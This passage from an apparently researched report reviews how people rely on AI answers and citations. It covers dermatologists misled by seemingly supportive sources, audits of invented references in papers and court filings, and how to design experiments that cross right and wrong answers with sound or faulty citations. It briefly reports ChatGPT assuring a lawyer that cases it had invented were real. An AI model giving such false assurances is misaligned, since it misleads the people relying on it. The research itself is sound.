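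The rate in the interviews is probably inflated, since a researcher was watching over Zoom and participants often saw sources only because they had asked ChatGPT for them. In Ding and colleagues' study, people chose their own questions and may already have known some of the answers. More people checked at least once with five citations (59 of 101) than with one (24 of 96), though they were also more likely to move the mouse over a citation number by accident when there were five.

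In the fourth study, participants rarely clicked on the references and often agreed with an answer without looking at them, yet satisfaction remained high. This was true even of systems such as Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

None of these participants had much to lose from a wrong answer, so people may check more when the answer affects their health or money. Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but they miss people who check without saying so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes 489,283 exchanges with chatbots and classifies the user's next message. "Where does it say that?" counts as checking. Carrying on with the conversation counts as accepting the answer, even if the user first opened a link, read the page and was satisfied.

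### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 medical questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA. Before giving a final answer, they had to rate whether each source supported what CORA had said. The researchers told them to judge this separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

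CORA helped overall. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones.

The effect on reliance shows up where the doctor and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor saw at least one supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor first wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
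| CORA wrong, doctor first right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and the doctor thought a citation supported it, the doctor gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When the doctor didn't think a citation supported it, this happened in 2 of 25. The doctors were specialists who had just read the sources, so the problem isn't confined to people who ignore citations.

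The doctors had good reason to trust an answer that appeared to have support. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most doctors saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But apparent support misled them in the minority of cases where the answer was wrong.

The figures don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The researchers didn't decide which citations would seem supportive, so the doctors' opinions of the answer may have affected how they judged the citations. A doctor who was already unsure, and found CORA's answer convincing, may have read the source more generously despite the instructions. The difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to be chance, but its exact size is very uncertain because there were few cases with a wrong answer.

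### Right answers that lose support

The same table contains some of the best evidence that a poor citation can make a right answer less credible. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, but no citation seemed to support CORA, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 33 of 50 cases. The same caution applies, because a doctor who was sure that CORA was wrong may have been quick to dismiss its sources.

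The published totals also imply that in six cases a doctor agreed with CORA on the right answer, then changed to a wrong one. The paper doesn't explain why. These changes may be slips, or something in the sources may have made the doctors doubt the right answer.

Other evidence suggests that people who find a bad citation become less confident in the answer but don't necessarily reject it. One of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' interviews became less sure of an answer when some links didn't open or had no relevant information. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers whose random citations they had checked about as much as answers with no citations, which suggests that finding a bad citation doesn't lower trust below what it would be with no citation.

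This may be sensible, because a dead link is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, particularly if the system often gives right answers with poor citations. But people also seem to treat missing sources as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. Such a user might reject a right answer after finding that its only link is dead.

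### Invented references in published papers

Copying leaves a public record, unlike the other effects. If a published paper cites a work that doesn't exist, its authors evidently didn't look the work up, or did so without noticing the problem, and the reviewers and editors missed it too.

Topaz and colleagues (2026), writing in The Lancet, looked for fabricated references in papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they checked about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

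Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated much higher numbers. They examined 111 million references in papers from PubMed Central and three preprint repositories, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). They estimate that papers added to the four collections in 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

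Nobody has a list of those references, because the figure is a statistical estimate. Zhao and colleagues searched several databases for the title of each reference and counted the ones they couldn't find. Some of the missing titles belong to real works that the databases lack, and others were misread by the software. The share of missing titles was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so the researchers treat everything above the earlier level as invented. By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN.

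Suppose, for example, that 1% of titles were missing before 2023 and 1.4% are missing now. The method assumes that ordinary errors have stayed at 1%, so it estimates that 0.4% of references are invented, without identifying which ones. The total for 2025 also assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

The two audits give very different figures for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central was gaining 8,140 invented references a month by August 2025, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in total. Part of the gap must come from what each audit could detect. The Lancet audit verified only references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for publications. This excluded 28.5 million of its 125.6 million references, and an invented reference may well have no identifier. Zhao and colleagues examined only a tenth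 of the recent papers in PubMed Central, so their monthly figure must be scaled up from a sample. The Lancet figure is better read as a minimum, and the monthly figure as an estimate that depends on its baseline.

Audits of single fields have found smaller numbers, but they also show an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references, spread across 14 papers, were invented. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

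Which references count as invented also depends on the definition. One of the 30 has a real title and the right conference but names none of the real authors. Zhao and colleagues matched only titles, so their method would have counted it as real.

### Is AI the cause?

None of these audits can show where a particular reference came from. Authors made mistakes in references long before chatbots existed, and a dishonest author can invent a reference without a chatbot.

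The timing of the increase in invented references, and the fields and papers where they appear, suggest that AI is a cause. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the increase follows the spread of chatbots, although the steepest part began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. On arXiv, invented references are more common in papers that show signs of AI writing, and in fields whose abstracts show more of those signs (a correlation of 0.44). The researchers call this consistent with AI being a major driver. I would go a little further for the overall rise, because it's hard to think of another change that would affect four such different collections at the same time.

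The audits can't show how the references got from the AI into the papers. An author may have copied a citation attached to a chatbot's answer, which is the case that matters for this report, but may also have asked for a list of references, let the AI write a whole section, or used it to tidy a bibliography that was correct to begin with. The audits also count only the mistakes that got through, so they don't show what share of invented references authors caught in time.

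The pattern suggests carelessness more than wholesale fabrication. Most of the increase comes from papers with a small share of invented references, and papers in which at least half the references are untraceable remain rare. We would expect this if authors take a mixture of real and invented references from an AI and check only some of them.

Later checks miss many of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because some untraceable references are to real works that the databases lack, and authors had no reason to remove those.

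Copying citations can also make the next person's check less reliable. Google Scholar builds entries from the reference lists of papers, so an invented work can get its own entry once somebody has cited it. A reader who looks up the title will then find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their own audit has the same weakness, because they counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. They would therefore have missed an invented reference that enough papers had copied.

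### Invented cases in court

Court filings often provide better evidence that AI was responsible for a wrong citation, because a judge can demand an explanation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were, instead of doing a search that would have exposed the error. Large firms have made similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report that Sullivan & Cromwell attributed errors in a court filing to AI.

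The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. It counts decisions rather than false citations, so a filing with 20 invented cases can count the same as a filing with one. Some entries concern invented quotations or misdescribed cases rather than nonexistent ones.

In some of these decisions the person responsible admitted using AI, but in others the judge inferred it or the other side alleged it. The database includes an error only if somebody noticed it and a judge wrote about it, so it can't show how many filings contain invented cases that nobody has noticed, or how many lawyers found the error before they filed. Opposing lawyers now have good reason to look up every case in a filing, so part of the growth may come from better detection.

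## How should a study vary mistakes in both the answer and the aid?

Unlike audits of papers and court filings, an experiment can show what people would have done with a better citation, or with none at all. The researchers decide which answers and which aids are wrong, then record what participants do with each combination.

### Six conditions

A crossed design varies the answer and the aid independently. The answer is right or wrong, and it comes with a sound aid, a faulty aid or no aid. That makes six conditions, or cells, and researchers can compare different pairs of cells to answer different questions.

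| Compare | With | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faulty aid | Wrong answer, no aid | Whether a faulty aid adds to the harm of a wrong answer |
| Wrong answer, sound aid | Wrong answer, no aid | Whether a sound aid helps people catch a wrong answer |
| Right answer, faulty aid | Right answer, no aid | Whether a faulty aid makes people reject right answers |
| Right answer, sound aid | Right answer, no aid | Whether a sound aid makes people accept right answers |
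| Wrong answer, faulty aid | Wrong answer, sound aid | Whether the quality of the aid matters when the answer is wrong |
| Right answer, no aid | Wrong answer, no aid | Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones without help |

A study needs cells without an aid to show whether sound aids help, faulty aids do harm, or both. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers with a sound citation and 75% with a faulty one. If they also accept 75% with no citation, sound citations help and faulty ones do no harm. If they accept 60% with no citation, faulty citations do harm and sound ones don't help.

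A comparison with no aid matters most to a company deciding whether to add citations to its product, because a test that compares only two versions of an aid can't show whether both are worse than none. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft report from March 2025, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues call it essential to test with users any measure meant to reduce overreliance, since such measures can backfire.

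The study also needs both right and wrong answers. If an aid raises acceptance of each by ten points, people are agreeing more often without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wrong answers can also change which aid looks best. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, people rated highlights chosen by humans above those from integrated gradients, but only when the AI's answer was right. Some effects on helpfulness and time appeared only once the researchers accounted for whether the answer was correct.

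### What earlier studies varied

Three experiments show how researchers usually set up such studies. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people solved logical reasoning problems with AI advice, and some also saw the five most important parts of the problem highlighted. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict, which came with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged AI solutions to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Depending on the group, the solution came alone or with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

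All three varied whether the AI was right and whether an explanation was present, but none varied whether the explanation was sound. The table compares them with studies from the two previous sections.

| Study | Aid | With and without the aid | Sound and faulty aids | Right and wrong answers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | Yes | No, all real and relevant | Yes | Both cells with faulty sources |
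| Kim and colleagues | Explanations | Yes | Not independently of the answer | Yes | Right answers with faulty explanations |
| Danry and colleagues | Explanations | Yes | Not independently of the answer | Yes | Right answers with faulty explanations, wrong answers with sound ones |
| Palod and colleagues | Explanations | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | Control over which explanations are faulty |
| *Show me the evidence* | Explanations | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | The same |
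| *Knowing About Knowing* | Highlights | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | The same |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanations | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | The same |
| Baer and colleagues | Highlights | No | Yes, at four levels | No, always right | All wrong answers, and right answers without highlights |
| Ding and colleagues | Citations | Yes | Yes, search results or random links | Not separated | Any comparison of right and wrong answers |
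| Li and Aral | References | Yes | Partly, one bad link among several | Not separated | The same, and responses with only bad links |

None of these studies fills all six cells. In most of the explanation studies, the explanation supports the answer whether or not it is correct, so the explanation tends to be good when the answer is right and bad when it is wrong. If people accept a wrong answer, we can't tell how much the flaw in the explanation contributed.

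In the research on citations, Kim and colleagues varied the correctness of the answer but used only sound sources, while the two studies with bad links didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their results can't be combined to show the effect of varying both, because Kim and colleagues recorded whether people gave the same answer as the AI, and the other two studies recorded ratings of trust.

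Some researchers have planted faults in explanations, including Morrison and colleagues with birds and Spitzer and colleagues with buildings. Baer and colleagues mention a third study, in which Cabitza and colleagues attached inconsistent explanations to logic puzzles. Baer and colleagues object that all three compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones, in tasks where people could often spot the error themselves. Findings about how well people notice blatant faults may not apply to subtle ones.

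### Why some cells are hard to fill

The hardest combination to create is a wrong answer with an accurate explanation. If every statement in an explanation is true and the reasoning holds, the conclusion is normally true too. For example, an accurate count of the Olympic Games each city has hosted can't support the wrong answer that Paris and Tokyo have hosted the same number.

Researchers can come close to pairing a wrong answer with an accurate explanation by using true facts that contradict the answer. One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong response answered "yes", then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. A reader who does the division can catch the mistake, so the figures are useful for checking even though they don't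 support the answer. But people may reject this answer because they notice that the response is inconsistent, without using the facts to check it.

The cell that pairs a wrong answer with a correct explanation is easier to fill when the evidence is never conclusive. A doctor can describe a patient's symptoms correctly and reason sensibly that they suggest flu, and the patient may still have something rarer. The cell is also easier to fill if the study is about faithfulness. "I counted from a list published before 2024" could be a faithful explanation of the wrong answer "two each". The researchers would have to know that the AI reached its answer this way, which in practice means simulating the AI, as Baer and colleagues did.

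Models asked to justify a right answer can give a faulty explanation, but this is uncommon. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 explanations for right ones. Researchers who want to test right answers with faulty explanations will probably have to insert the faults themselves, for instance by replacing 2024 with 1936 in the list of years when Paris hosted the Olympics.

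Citations are easier because the page exists independently of the answer. Researchers can put the same link to an accurate list of hosts under "yes, three to two" or under "no, two each". An auditor measuring citation precision would fail the link under the wrong answer because the page contradicts the claim, but a user who wants to catch mistakes needs that link. In an experiment about checking, researchers therefore have to define a sound citation as one whose page is accurate and settles the question.

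The definition of "faulty" raises a further problem, because some faults do different things to right and wrong answers.

| Where the citation leads | Under "Yes, three to two" | Under "No, two each" |
|---|---|---|
| An error page | Settles nothing | Settles nothing |
| A page about the 1924 Games alone | Settles nothing | Settles nothing |
| A list of hosts from before 2024 | Contradicts a right answer | Confirms a wrong answer |

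A dead link or an incomplete page is the same fault whichever answer it accompanies. An outdated list pushes readers towards "two each" whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, so it should increase both overreliance and underreliance among people who read it. That effect is worth studying separately, because a study that mixed outdated lists with dead links would average two different effects. A good fault to test first is a page that is on topic but lacks the needed fact, since audits of real citations often found this fault and it can be paired with both right and wrong answers.

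### Building the materials for a citation study

Researchers can make all six versions of the Olympic question from two answers and two pages. Participants see "yes" or "no", with a link to an accurate list of hosts, a link to a page about the 1924 Games, or no link. The researchers need perhaps a dozen questions like it.

The study should use questions that participants can't answer unaided, because people who know the answer don't need the citation. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 yes-or-no style questions from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts. They asked 50 people to answer from memory and kept the 12 questions that fewer than half got right.

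That rule has a drawback for a study of faulty aids. On two-choice questions, a score below 50% means that most people choose the wrong answer, and participants accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers even without an aid. A faulty citation could then raise acceptance by at most 22 percentage points, so a real harm would be harder to detect. Questions on which people score close to 50% leave more room for acceptance to rise or fall. A pilot of 50 people is also rather small for sorting questions. If exactly half the population would get a question right, its score will fall between about 36% and 64% in most pilots of that size.

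Some participants will already know some of the answers. In *Knowing About Knowing*, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, which shows whether those who changed their answer had first been right or wrong. But people rarely commit to an answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may make them less willing to change it. Palod and colleagues reached a reasonable compromise by having participants rate how familiar each problem was and requiring only those who claimed to know the answer to give it before seeing the AI's.

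Using one type of error per study, or at least an equal number of each type, keeps the result interpretable. Li and Aral mixed dead and irrelevant links, but included too few irrelevant ones for a precise estimate.

A researcher who prefers fabricated references should copy the way models invent them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes an earlier audit by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and found that the invented ones often combined real authors with titles that didn't exist. A planted reference to a made-up historian would be easier to catch than one that credits a real historian of the Olympics with a book they never wrote.

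The sound and faulty versions should match in everything except the fault, including length and fluency, because participants may otherwise be responding to another difference. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT's responses to their questions ran from 48 to 213 words, and only some used bullet points. They therefore asked for a single paragraph of at most 180 words, and used the same prompt, "Why is [this] the correct answer", for right and wrong answers. They made the versions without an explanation by deleting it from the versions that had one, which kept the wording of the answer identical.

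Sound and faulty citations should look alike in site name, page title and any preview text. If the sound links go to Wikipedia and the faulty ones to an unknown blog, the study may measure the effect of Wikipedia's reputation. Using two pages from the same site avoids this, such as Wikipedia's list of host cities and its article on the 1924 Games. The pages should also be about equally long, with the relevant passage equally easy to find. Saved copies are safer than live pages, which can change or disappear during the study.

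At least two people who don't know which version is which should independently check every answer and page. They should record whether the answer is right, whether the page is accurate, and whether the page settles the question and, if so, which answer it supports. The researchers can then repair or drop any item the raters disagree on. A rater with a search engine would probably have caught Danry and colleagues' mistake about the color of an aircraft's black box. Raters can also score how convincing each response sounds, to test whether the matching worked.

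A study should check separately whether each response contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues did this by comparing every pair of statements in each response, which was feasible because the texts were short and needed no special knowledge. They couldn't verify every statement on the cited pages. A study that depends on those pages being accurate would need to verify at least the passages relevant to the question.

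The first pilot finds questions that people can't answer. A second pilot should test whether the sound citations help people answer correctly, by telling a small group to open every link before answering. Kim and colleagues' participants often accepted wrong answers even after opening a source. If people in the pilot read the accurate page and still get the question wrong, the page is too long or too confusing to count as sound. If they nearly always get it right, poor results in the main study probably mean that people didn't open the link.

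A pilot also helps set the number of participants. Kim and colleagues used their pilot data in a power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They aimed for at least 300, recruited 320 and excluded 12, mostly for failing an attention check. They published their analysis plan beforehand, including the rules for excluding people, so they couldn't choose those rules to suit the results.

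Each participant should see a question only once, because a second version would reveal what the researchers had changed. With 12 questions and six cells, each person can see two questions per cell. The researchers can prepare six versions of the survey so that every question appears in every cell equally often. Otherwise, the faulty citations might fall on the hardest questions by chance.

### Planted errors and errors from real systems

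Planted errors make this rotation possible. The researchers can give any question a right or wrong answer and any answer a sound or faulty page, so a difference between cells must come from either what they changed or chance. But planted errors may differ from those that users meet. A researcher who invents a fault usually knows exactly what is wrong with it, and may make it too obvious or work so hard to hide it that it becomes too subtle.

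Errors collected from real systems don't have this problem, but a model usually gets hard questions wrong and easy ones right, so its wrong answers differ from its right ones in more than correctness. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which makes the comparison between kinds of explanation fair, but not the comparison between right and wrong answers, because those were answers to different problems.

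*Show me the evidence* had a similar limit. It used only eight claims, chosen to balance true with false ones and correct with incorrect AI verdicts. With so few claims, a single unusually confusing one can make wrong verdicts in general look more persuasive than they are.

Collected errors are also scarce for some combinations of answer and aid. Judging by Kim and colleagues' count of contradictions, a researcher could look through many right answers before finding enough with the same kind of flaw in the aid. Those answers may be unusual in other ways.

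Kim and colleagues' own method lies between the two. They chose whether each answer was right or wrong, but ChatGPT wrote the explanation and Perplexity found the sources. They report that the texts resembled what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question. For a study of faulty citations, a good variant would start from a real system's error. The researchers take an answer that an audit found its cited page does not support, keep that page as the faulty citation, and find an accurate page on the same site to replace it. They then write the opposite answer in the same style. The other five versions therefore differ from the original only in the features the study varies.

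An aid can also fail by leaving something out, and researchers almost have to plant such failures to study them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted to see whether participants would still find them. Nobody would notice these misses in ordinary use, so the researchers could have collected real examples only by checking the whole text themselves.

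### How often errors should occur

A crossed study is most efficient when half of the answers are wrong, as they were in the study by Kim and colleagues. Palod and colleagues did the same, arguing that when the AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well and all explanations seem to work. In *Knowing About Knowing*, the advice was right on four of every six tasks.

Keeping the AI's error rate realistic requires many more participants. Suppose each participant answers 12 questions and the researchers want 300 responses to cases where both the AI's answer and the aid are wrong. If half the AI's answers are wrong and a third of those have a faulty aid, each participant supplies two such responses, so the study needs 150 people. If only one answer in ten is wrong, each participant supplies 0.4 on average, so the study needs 750.

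Participants in the cheaper version, which has many errors, may notice how often the AI is wrong and become more suspicious than real users. Microsoft also cautions that rare mistakes may be harder to spot. The study could therefore understate overreliance on a product that seldom makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues limited this suspicion by never telling participants whether an answer was right, but those who opened the sources could still find out.

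One remedy is to add questions with right answers and sound citations. If participants answer 24 of these along with the 12 experimental questions, only six of the 36 answers are wrong, or about 17%. At the pace of Kim and colleagues' participants, however, 36 questions would take over 40 minutes, and tired people check less. Another option is to run the study at two error rates, with a different group for each, and see whether the effect of the aid changes.

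The crossed design also removes the correlation between faulty aids and wrong answers. In real products, a faulty citation may well be a sign that the answer is wrong, but in a balanced study half of the answers are right whether the citation is faulty or sound. A participant who rejects an answer because its citation leads to an irrelevant page may be following a sensible rule that the experiment has made useless. Mishra and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when they trusted separate verdicts that agreed. The design shows how people respond to a faulty aid, but whether that response would help them depends on how often faulty aids and wrong answers occur together in the product they use.

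### Warnings, links and pay

Most AI products carry a notice that the output may contain mistakes, so participants are in an unusual situation if they see no notice or if researchers tell them that some links are fake. The simplest solution is to show the product's ordinary notice in every cell and test anything stronger in a separate experiment. In a September 2024 talk, a Microsoft researcher called such notices only partly useful because they don't cover incomplete output. This omission matters for a study whose faulty pages are incomplete. Liao cites a 2019 finding that telling people a system's accuracy changes how much they rely on it, but that the effect fades once they see how it performs.

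Participants must be able to open the links, or they can't tell sound citations from faulty ones. An extra group whose links don't open can still be useful, because it isolates the effect of seeing a citation. Many people will ignore even working links. If the researchers have matched everything visible, participants who never open a link should respond the same way to sound and faulty citations. A clear difference in their responses suggests that something on the screen revealed the fault.

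How people can check the answers also matters. Kim and colleagues' participants could check them only through the sources. Palod and colleagues removed even that option by choosing high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the solution. This makes the explanation as influential as possible, which suits a study of persuasion, but a study of checking has to give people a way to check. *Show me the evidence* gave people the evidence for a limited time, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared and they had to decide.

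Pay affects whether checking is worth the effort. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75, or about $14.70 an hour, however well they did. Participants took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source. At that hourly rate, the extra minute was worth roughly 25 cents, but they received no extra pay for checking.

Palod and colleagues added 25 cents for each correct judgment to give people a reason to read the explanations, but that may not be enough to make them open links. Suppose half the answers are wrong and checking always reveals the truth. By the calculation in the first section, a participant who would otherwise accept every answer gains 12.5 cents on average by checking, but the minute it takes is worth 25 cents, so the participant does better to skip the check. With a one-dollar bonus, the average gain would be 50 cents and checking would be worthwhile.

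There is no single correct amount to pay participants. A flat fee may match the stakes for someone who is idly curious, but not for someone checking the dose of a medicine. If the researchers can afford it, they can offer different bonuses to different groups, since people in the earlier maze experiments relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

### Should each person see every condition?

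Showing everyone every combination, as Kim and colleagues did, needs fewer people, and each person, trusting or suspicious, contributes data to every combination. But it also teaches people to compare the combinations. One participant called missing links "a red flag", and 28 wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. People who had never seen this AI give links or explanations would have had less reason to find their absence suspicious. Participants may therefore accept answers without an aid less often than users of a product that has no aids, which would make the aids look more persuasive than they are.

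Palod and colleagues gave each person only one kind of explanation, so participants couldn't contrast different kinds. But with 25 people in each group, a few unusually trusting participants could noticeably shift a group's result.

For a citation study, a mixture of the two seems best. One group never sees citations, and the other sees them on every answer, half sound and half faulty. Both groups see right and wrong answers. With 12 questions per person, 100 people in the citation group and 50 in the other would give 300 responses in each of the six cells. The total of 150 people is the same as when everyone sees every condition, but comparisons between the groups are less precise because the groups contain different people.

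Within the citation group, finding one bad link might change how people treat the next. Ding and colleagues saw no sign of this, but so few of their participants checked citations that the study could easily have missed it. Randomizing the order spreads any such effect evenly over the cells, and researchers can also analyze each person's first faulty citation separately.

### Telling participants what was false

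Some participants will leave such a study believing something untrue unless the researchers correct it. Kim and colleagues ended by reminding participants that some responses might have contained inaccurate information, but the reminder didn't identify which ones. A person who had accepted the false claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs would have no particular reason to change their mind.

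A better debriefing lists every question the participant saw, the correct answer and a page that supports it. It should include the questions the AI answered correctly, because a faulty page or explanation can teach a false fact alongside a correct answer, and because a general warning may lead people to doubt what was true. Spitzer and colleagues found that misleading explanations made people worse at the task when they worked without the AI, which suggests that ending the experiment doesn't undo the damage. The researchers could ask a few of the questions again after the debriefing to check whether participants understood the corrections.

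Participants who quit halfway also need the corrections, so the researchers should put a link to them on the start page or send it by message. A study that tests what people remember a week later is harder to justify, because an immediate correction would spoil the test and a delayed one leaves people misinformed in the meantime. The delay may be acceptable for odd facts about mammals, but it probably isn't for questions about medicines, where researchers would do better to use invented drugs that nobody can take.

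## How are the results measured, and what do they say about a real product?

A study that tests right and wrong answers, each with a sound aid, a faulty aid or no aid, produces a percentage for each of the six combinations. The table shows invented results for a set of yes-or-no questions.

| | No aid | Sound aid | Faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers: share accepted | 85% | 95% | 75% |
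| Right answers: final decision correct | 85% | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers: share accepted | 70% | 45% | 85% |
| Wrong answers: final decision correct | 30% | 55% | 15% |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects the wrong answer has chosen the right one, so the last two rows add up to 100%. But on an open question, a user who rejects 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum may choose 1985, which is also wrong, so researchers have to record acceptance and accuracy separately.

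### What to record

Kim and colleagues recorded eight measures for every question, including the first five in the next table. They did not need the sixth because they planted no faults in their aids.

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The final answer matches the AI's | The person might have given that answer anyway |
| Accuracy | The final answer is correct | It can rise just because people accept more answers |
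| Confidence | A rating of one's own final answer from 1 to 7 | It can rise for wrong decisions too |
| Links opened | At least one click on a source | Opening a page isn't the same as reading it |
| Time | Minutes from seeing the question to moving on | A slow answer may reflect care or confusion |
| Noticing the fault | A question about the aid after the final answer | Some people find fault with everything |

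Researchers can easily leave out a measure that later turns out to matter. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether participants had looked at the AI's separate verdicts, so they can't tell whether people ignored disagreements between the verdicts or never saw them. The researchers also made everyone view each advert for at least 20 seconds, which discourages careless clicking but makes time a poor measure of effort because nobody can finish sooner.

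To find out whether people noticed a fault, researchers can ask "Was anything wrong with the source?" If they ask after every question, participants will start looking for faults, so it is safer to ask only at the end, while showing the last few responses again. They should also ask about sources that had no fault. If people object to 60% of the faulty sources and 55% of the others, they have noticed very little.

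Many studies report only some of these results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance as a separate measure. If a study measured only overreliance, an aid that made people reject every AI answer would score very well.

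### Why trust ratings aren't enough

Asking people how much they trust the AI doesn't show which answers they accept, though it would be simpler. If trust rises after a company adds citations, people may be accepting more right answers, more wrong ones, or the same answers as before.

People's behavior can also change while their reported trust stays the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. But when a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time without highlights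 and 38.9% with them. This difference was only just statistically significant.

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are at best a rough measure of their actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, so a citation that gets people to check could well lower these ratings.

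Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they may help predict whether people will keep using a product, but they can't replace a count of which answers people accepted.

### Who changed their mind?

Acceptance is also a flawed measure, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore compare people's final answers with their first ones. The next table shows this comparison for 200 invented responses.

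| First answer | AI's answer | Responses | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 2 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. Here it is 20/40, or 50%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep the right answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Here it is 42/60, or 70%.

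They leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This makes a large difference. In the example, people accepted 56 of the 100 wrong answers, but in only 18 of those cases had they started with a right answer and changed it after seeing the AI's. In the other 38, they were already wrong.

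A study should report both ratios, since a person who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighted features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

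The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, had a relative AI reliance of 64% and a relative self-reliance of 65%.

Readers have to check how each study defines its ratios. Passi and colleagues use the similar name "correct AI reliance" for all agreement with right answers, even when the person was right from the start. By that definition, the figure in the invented example is 78% instead of 50%.

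The ratios can also be based on very few cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. A typical participant was right at first about four or five of those eight, so a single decision could change their relative self-reliance by more than 20 percentage points. The average over many people is more reliable than any one person's score.

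For questions with a numerical answer, researchers can measure how far people move towards the AI's figure, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as the weight of advice. Suppose a user guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, the AI answers 40,000, and the user settles on 35,000. The user has moved 15,000 of the 20,000 between the first guess and the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.75. A high weight is good only if the AI's figure is more accurate than the user's first guess.

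### How much reliance would have been best?

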